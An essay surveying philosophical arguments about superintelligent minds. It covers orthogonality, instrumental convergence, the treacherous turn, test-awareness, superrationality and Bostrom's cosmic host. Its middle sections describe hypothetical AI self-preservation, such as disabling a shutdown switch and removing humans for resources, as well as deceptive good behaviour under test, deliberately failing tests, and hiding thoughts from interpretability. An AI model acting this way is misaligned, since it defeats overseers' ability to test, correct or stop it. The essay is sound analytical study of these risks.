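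The result depends on the assumption that God would rather stay hidden. If we reverse only that preference, he reveals himself, she believes, and both get their best outcome. Brams doesn't claim to know God's preferences. He expects some readers to reject his definitions of omniscience and the other powers, and invites them to try their own.

Brams also argues that in some games a superior being might do well to act arbitrarily, so that humans can't work out his strategy, and he connects this with the problem of evil. A sceptical theist believes that God has a good reason for each evil he permits. If God acted arbitrarily, a particular evil might have no reason of its own, and Brams asks whether a benevolent God could behave this way. He also finds many games in which a superior being does no better than an ordinary player would in his place, so the human can't tell from the outcome which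 of them she played.

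## What arguments about superintelligence assume about its mind

Brams had to decide what a superior being wanted before he could work out how it would play. People who predict what a superintelligence would do must likewise make assumptions about its aims, how far ahead it plans and how it makes choices, because nobody has observed one. Some of these assumptions make it very unlike us, but the predictions also depend on it being like us in some way.

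### Intelligence and final goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

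Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on what he means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If intelligence is only this kind of skill, two minds can reason identically and share no final goals, just as a locksmith and a burglar can know the same things about locks and use that knowledge for different purposes.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain normally, except for pain on a future Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning to get what he wants, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays, and that skill is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

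Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a slightly narrower thesis. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. For other goals, Armstrong begins with AIXI, an idealised reward-seeking agent that chooses actions by the same procedure whether we reward it for making paperclips or for curing diseases. He calls AIXI the best such agent in theory. Leike and Hutter's results put that in doubt, because a bad prior can hamper AIXI. But it would hamper AIXI equally with either goal, so their results don't count against the thesis.

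Nobody can build AIXI, so Armstrong adds a second step. Suppose an agent with unlimited computing power had a goal, G, and tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G efficiently. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible. Someone who thinks no intelligent machine could have goal G must therefore say that the agent would fail. They must also say that a human society would fail even with a million years, huge resources and every reason to try, and that no course of training or evolution could produce the machine. Armstrong also treats the society itself as an agent, so they would have to say that it could not achieve G either.

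If a rich country hired millions of talented people to count sand, as in Armstrong's example, they might do it very well, but they would be counting for their wages. The example therefore doesn't show that anyone could have counting as a final goal. Armstrong's other cases are better evidence for that, because a designer or a training process could give a machine the goal directly.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which are likely. Armstrong says it is mainly useful as a warning to designers that they can't assume a clever machine will be good. Bostrom goes further, claiming that simple goals like counting would be easier to build into a machine than human values. This seems right if programmers write the goal themselves. But when a system gets its goals from training, as language models do, a goal that can be stated briefly isn't necessarily the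 easiest to produce.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Some philosophers think that any sufficiently rational agent would have to behave morally. Alan Gewirth argued for this view in *Reason and Morality* (1978), and Armstrong cites it as worth answering. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a certain level of well-being to act at all, and must therefore claim a right to them. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent with purposes, so consistency requires her to grant the same right to every other agent.

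Gewirth's argument needs every agent to have the concept of a right, but an alien or a machine might plan well without it. A machine that calculates pi needs electricity, and it can work out that it will produce fewer digits if someone cuts off the supply. It doesn't follow that the machine must think anyone *ought* to leave the supply alone. The argument could therefore fail to apply to the machine even before the part about consistency.

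A simpler objection, which is behind Swinburne's view of God, is that a more intelligent mind would discover moral truths and be moved by them. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anybody to act. Bostrom doesn't want to rely on Hume, so he says that a mind might grasp moral truths but have a stronger desire that overrides them. He adds that high intelligence might not lead to moral beliefs, or that the mind might be so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires. A mind could also plan perfectly but lack whatever faculty people need to understand morality fully.

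The last of these replies has a problem. Armstrong expects a superhuman AI to outdo the best humans at almost every task, including discussing ethics, so it would be odd if this AI understood less about cruelty than a six-year-old. But it could understand ethics well without being motivated to act on it. Similarly, an atheist who studies a religion may know what it forbids and decide hard cases better than most believers, without following its dietary rules himself.

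An objector could answer that the atheist doesn't *fully* understand the religion, and that a mind which fully understood morality would care about it. If caring is part of what "fully" means, this is true by definition, and the AI lacks full understanding. The objector would then have to show that lacking it made the AI worse at something else, such as making paperclips.

### What almost any goal would need

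Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do, even if it could want anything. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

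A machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible will compute more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gets more computers. People use energy and materials that it could use to build and run computers, and they may also try to switch it off. It would therefore have a reason to get rid of them even if it felt no hostility toward them.

The instrumental convergence thesis assumes that a superintelligence shares our standards for choosing means to ends. It also makes assumptions about the form of the superintelligence's aims, such as how far into the future they extend. A machine can be extremely intelligent and still care only about the next ten days. Suppose a machine counts a million grains of sand a day, and its owner will switch it off after ten days. It can disable the switch, but this takes a whole day. If it wants to count as many grains as possible in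 the next ten days, it should leave the switch alone, because disabling it would lower the total from ten million to nine million. If it wants to count as many as possible in the next ten years, it should disable the switch, because this would raise the total from ten million to about 3.6 billion.

Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead an agent to gather resources without limit. He imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly, then collect material for better measuring instruments. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will continue forever if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. A person who was 99.99% sure would stop checking. The agent continues because of how it makes decisions, and the coherence theorems don't show that every capable mind must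 decide that way.

Bostrom himself, like Bales, doubts that every agent would try to become perfectly coherent. He also lists exceptions to his thesis. An agent with reliable advisers may not want more intelligence, and the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its own brain after it finds a good rock and attaches itself permanently. An agent might also change its final goals on purpose, for example to become a partner others can trust, or because part of a goal takes up memory and will almost never matter.

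Other powerful agents make prediction harder still. If rivals have already taken the nearby stars, a newcomer may gain nothing by trying to expand. Bostrom says nobody fully understands how a superintelligence should act if it suspects that others like it exist. His clearest predictions are therefore about a superintelligence that has no rivals and always wants to achieve more of its long-term goal.

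### A mind with no self to protect

In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) describes a superior mind with very different motives. He asks what it would take for a mind to surpass humans in more than speed, size or numbers, which is roughly what Bostrom later called quality superintelligence. He argues that such a mind would have moved beyond the idea of the self.

Unlike an infant, an older child can distinguish how things seem from how they are, and can investigate the difference. A person with this ability can wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything she perceives is an illusion, and decide that she can be certain only of her own existence as a thinker. Shanahan thinks people who reach this stage come to picture an inner self cut off from the world. They can't solve the puzzles this creates, and they fear the self's extinction. A "post-reflective" mind would have worked through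 the same puzzles until they no longer troubled it.

Shanahan bases the idea on Wittgenstein's later philosophy and on Buddhist thought. He finds little reliable evidence that any human has reached this condition, and he attributes this to our brains having evolved to protect individuals and their offspring. A machine might reach it more easily. The philosopher John Campbell imagined intelligent creatures that frequently split in two and merge with one another, passing on their memories each time. Shanahan adds quiet periods in between so they can finish a train of thought. They could do science and suspect that the world was an illusion, but "I think, therefore I am" would mean little to them. They might conclude only that there is thought, as Bertrand Russell suggested. Software could exist this way because computers can copy and combine memories.

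Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective mind to reproduce or improve itself. If every superior mind were like this, the series of ever more intelligent machines that some people predict would stop at the first one.

A mind like this would not fear death for its own sake, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that fear. He expects advanced software to duplicate itself and swap memories, much as Campbell's creatures do, and infers that it would protect its goals more than any particular copy of itself. A firefighter who had stopped believing in the self might enter a burning house more calmly, but she would still check her oxygen if she wanted to get the children out. Similarly, a post-reflective mind that wanted digits of pi would need some computer to keep running, even if it didn't care which one.

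Shanahan must therefore assume that a mind that loses its sense of self also loses most of its other desires. Buddhist training aims at both, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. He offers an argument that only a post-reflective mind could surpass ours. He suggests that sophisticated thinking requires a huge number of processes to work together on one problem. We would naturally describe such a unified system as conscious and able to suffer, and a reflective being that can suffer would want to be free of suffering altogether. Each step is open to doubt; the leaking submarine, for instance, had to set priorities among its tasks without having to suffer.

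Shanahan says his essay explores one possibility and is not a forecast. He accepts that many powerful and destructive AIs might never become post-reflective.

### Good behaviour under test

It might seem safer to test an AI than to argue about its motives. Danaher, writing in 2015, examines Bostrom's reasons for doubting this. He first sets out the argument for catastrophe in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as three premises:

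1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and use it to shape the future.
2. It could have almost any final goal.
3. Whatever its final goal, it would probably pursue intermediate goals that conflict with human interests, such as taking resources that people need.

Critics reply that we could keep a new AI in a closed, simulated environment, test it repeatedly, and release it only if it always behaved well. Bostrom answers that an AI with hostile goals would see the advantage of behaving well until nobody could stop it. He calls this change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". The AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to seem weak. It might even let its makers destroy it, if it expected them to build a successor with the same goal.

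Danaher compares Bostrom's argument about AI with sceptical theism. Sceptical theists argue that we can't conclude that an evil is pointless just because it seems so, since a far greater mind may have plans we can't see. Bostrom argues, for the same reason, that we can't conclude that an AI is harmless just because it seems so.

Danaher then argues that Bostrom faces a dilemma. If AIs can hide their abilities this well, a dangerous one may already exist, such as Google's self-driving car or Watson, an IBM program that had won a television quiz. We could dismiss this idea as absurd, and engineers could go on trusting careful tests, just as everyone sensibly expects the sun to rise tomorrow despite Hume's argument that past sunrises don't prove it will. Or we could accept that we have no idea what a superintelligence might do. In that case, Danaher thinks, we should be more worried than Bostrom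 is and stop all AI research.

Danaher doesn't choose between the two, but he considers what might favour the second. A believer can look for God's intentions in the whole of creation, while testers see only what an AI does in an artificial setting. People may object that we would lose the benefits of AI if the research ended. He answers that if appearances are so unreliable, we can't tell whether something that benefits us now will harm us later.

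The comparison with Hume is misleading, however, because being watched makes a spy behave well but has no effect on whether the sun rises. How much we can learn from a test depends on how often the AI recognises it as a test. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and it then passes twenty tests. Suppose also that a harmless AI always passes, and that a hostile one fails whenever it doesn't realise it is being tested.

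| Chance that a hostile AI recognises each test | Probability that it is hostile after twenty passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 99% | about 8% |
| 90% | about 1% |

We can therefore give tests some weight without trusting them completely, because we can try to measure how well AIs recognise them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to make this distinction. Recognising a test is necessary for the treacherous turn, but it doesn't show that a model has anything to hide.

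Researchers can also look inside a model, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they traced words in its internal activity. Bostrom expects a clever enough AI to suspect that people are watching and to adjust its thoughts. This assumes that the AI can control its inner workings as well as it controls its words, though a human spy has no such control over her nerve cells.

The treacherous turn argument also assumes that we understand the AI quite well. The AI must want something, know that people are testing it, compare the results of revealing its aims now or later, and be willing to wait. Human conspirators reason this way. Yet Danaher also quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how we could reason with a machine that is "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of". If we understood nothing about how such a machine chose its actions, we would have no more reason to expect deception than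 honesty.

We can predict that a superintelligence will deceive us and still call its mind unfathomable, if we mean only that we can't foresee its methods. A beginner playing a grandmaster knows they will lose but not which moves will beat them. Bostrom's 2012 paper takes this position, saying that we can predict a superintelligence's intermediate goals but not the specific actions it will take to achieve them. We can predict deception even without knowing the AI's final goal, as long as it reasons from ends to means as we do. Sceptical theists can't leave God's aims open in this way, because their view requires those aims to be good.

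### Cooperating with minds that reason alike

Expecting another mind to reason as we do can also be grounds for trusting it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives your payoff, and the other player faces the same choice.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
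| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get one more by defecting. But if you both reason this way, you each get 1 when you could have had 3.

Hofstadter (1985) argues that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. If reasoning leads you to an answer, it will lead the other player there too, so you can only end up with 3 each if you both cooperate or 1 each if you both defect. He called this superrationality. *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes him describing the idea that everyone will do what you do as "simply a statement of faith that reasoning is universal, at least among rational thinkers".

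Hofstadter's own readers gave him little support. He announced a lottery whose prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries, and let people claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard. He later estimated that 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Their best plan would have been for each to enter once with a probability of 1 in 6,667, which would have made the prize worth nearly $520,000 on average. Instead, more than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry, 33 claimed a million, and 14 claimed a googolplex. That number has more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the prize was worth nothing.

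Even players who do reason alike may not cooperate. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematical logician, invented a game in which twenty people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others will hold back is greater than 10%. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least 89% likely to hold back.

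Hofstadter would have held back without hesitation, while Wolf would have pushed. Thinking about this, Hofstadter noticed what he called "reverberant doubt". You worry slightly that one player may waver, then realise that the others probably have the same worry. That makes it more likely that someone will push, so your worry grows until you push the button yourself. He observed that brilliant logicians might talk themselves into pushing when less clever people would all have held back.

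### How many minds must mirror yours?

Cooperation can pay even if many of the minds you might meet don't reason as you do. Suppose a share *f* of them will mirror your choice in the prisoner's dilemma. The rest take no account of how you decide, and each cooperates with probability *q*. Your expected payoffs are:

- if you cooperate: 3*f* + (1 − *f*) × 3*q*
- if you defect: *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 + 3*q*)

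The first minus the second is 3*f* − 1, so cooperating is better when *f* is more than 1/3. The value of *q* makes no difference, because against someone who ignores your choice, defecting gets you 1 more than cooperating, whatever they do. Against someone who mirrors your choice, cooperating gets you 2 more than defecting. If half the minds mirror you, cooperating leaves you 0.5 better off on average, and if only a fifth do, it leaves you 0.4 worse off.

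There might also be minds that do the opposite of whatever you do. Cooperating with one of these gets you 0 instead of the 4 you would get by defecting. If a share *g* of minds are like this, cooperating gets you more on average only when *f* is greater than *g* + 1/3.

Causal decision theorists reject these calculations. They judge an action only by what it causes, and your choice doesn't affect what the other player does. If a fraction *c* of the other players are going to cooperate, you will get 3*c* on average by cooperating and 3*c* + 1 by defecting, so they conclude that you should defect. If another player mirrors you, your choice is a sign of theirs but doesn't cause it. Similarly, if a gene made people enjoy coffee and also gave them heart disease, coffee drinkers would have worse hearts, but giving up coffee wouldn't help.

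Evidential decision theorists judge an action by what they would expect to happen if they learned they had taken it, so they cooperate when *f* is high enough. Their case is strongest when the players are exact copies in identical rooms. A causal decision theorist who plays her own copy knows they will both defect and get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. She can reply that the cooperators are lucky to be playing other cooperators, and that each would still have gained by defecting.

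Philosophers all understand both arguments but haven't settled this dispute, which counts against Hofstadter's belief that reasoning is universal. Two minds may agree on every law of logic and every probability and still disagree about what to do. An alien who had thought hard about such games could be a causal decision theorist, and would then ignore your choice.

### Bargains with distant civilisations

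*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends superrationality to beings we can never meet. Some physical theories imply that the universe is vast or infinite, or that there are many universes. If so, some distant beings probably make decisions much as we do.

Oesterheld argues that serving a distant being's values makes it more likely that she serves yours, even though neither of you can affect the other. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little is left where you live. You could reduce it slightly more, which would be worth 1 to you, or help create a happy society that makes interesting art and does science, which would be worth 100 to distant beings who care about such things. Somewhere there may be a being who cares mainly about art and whose world is already full of it, but where animals suffer in ways she could easily prevent.

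A weaker connection between choices may be enough when there are many players. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, each of twenty people can either give every other player $2 or take $5. Each ends up with $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. An evidential decision theorist should give if giving would lead her to expect at least three more of the other nineteen to give than taking would. That is about 16% of them, compared with a third in the two-player game.

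Oesterheld's argument requires distant beings to make decisions as we do, since otherwise we could learn nothing about their choices from ours. It also requires them to have different aims, because if they shared ours, each side could pursue its own aims and would gain little from a bargain. He therefore defends a version of the orthogonality thesis. We also need some idea of what these beings value, which he tries to infer mainly from how minds and cultures evolve. If that evidence is weak, we might do a lot of work for them that they don't want.

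It is even harder to estimate how many of them decide as we do. We can't observe any distant civilisation, so we can't find out whether the share is above or below the threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later work on the idea, which researchers now call evidential cooperation in large worlds. The list includes the question of whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs. The Center says the subject isn't currently one of its research priorities.

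Bostrom had mentioned a similar possibility in a 2012 footnote. A superintelligence that followed evidential decision theory might adopt altruistic goals towards distant agents like itself, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same. It could also keep its original goals and act as if it had the altruistic ones. So, depending on its decision theory, even a machine that cared only about paperclips might spend some of its resources on what other minds wanted.

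### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, puts superintelligent machines and gods in the same category. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, people running a computer simulation that we live in, or a divine being. He thinks such a host probably exists, because it could arise in many ways. An infinite universe, for example, would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

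The members of the host might share rules, which Bostrom calls cosmic norms. These might arise because the members develop similar values as they advance, or because members that start with different values cooperate by predicting one another's choices, as Oesterheld's distant civilisations do. Bostrom argues that we should respect such norms and build any superintelligence to do the same. He compares us to a passenger in a sleeping compartment who is strong enough to close the window but knows that everyone else wants it open.

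This doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis. Final goals could vary without limit among possible minds and still be similar among the minds that actually arise, if the same pressures shape most of them. But similar goals don't guarantee that minds will get along. Bostrom points out that if every existing superintelligence wanted high reward for itself, a new one that also wanted high reward for itself wouldn't benefit the others.

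*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions, including that alien and artificial minds come to think alike and that aliens want to expand. The objection is fair, because members of the host could cooperate at a distance only if they could predict one another's choices. Even if they could cooperate, we would need to know what they had agreed on before we could comply.

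Bostrom accepts that we may have no access to the host's moral opinions except through our own thinking about morality. Yet he tentatively infers that the host may want us to build superintelligence and may dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never will. He argues that a superintelligence willing to serve the host would be useful for a very wide range of host values. Even a host that would prefer it not to exist would lose little, since the superintelligence could work this out and shut itself down. This is another argument from instrumental convergence, and it works only if the superintelligence we build obeys the host, since Bostrom says a quarrelsome one might be unwelcome.

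*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) takes the argument as support for a kind of religious belief. It holds that anyone who trusts in a superhuman future for humanity can't coherently doubt that superhuman intelligence already exists. But someone could consistently expect our descendants to be the first superhuman intelligences. The cosmic host is also much closer to Brams's superior being than to the God of Aquinas, since its members predict, bargain and adjust their choices to those of others.
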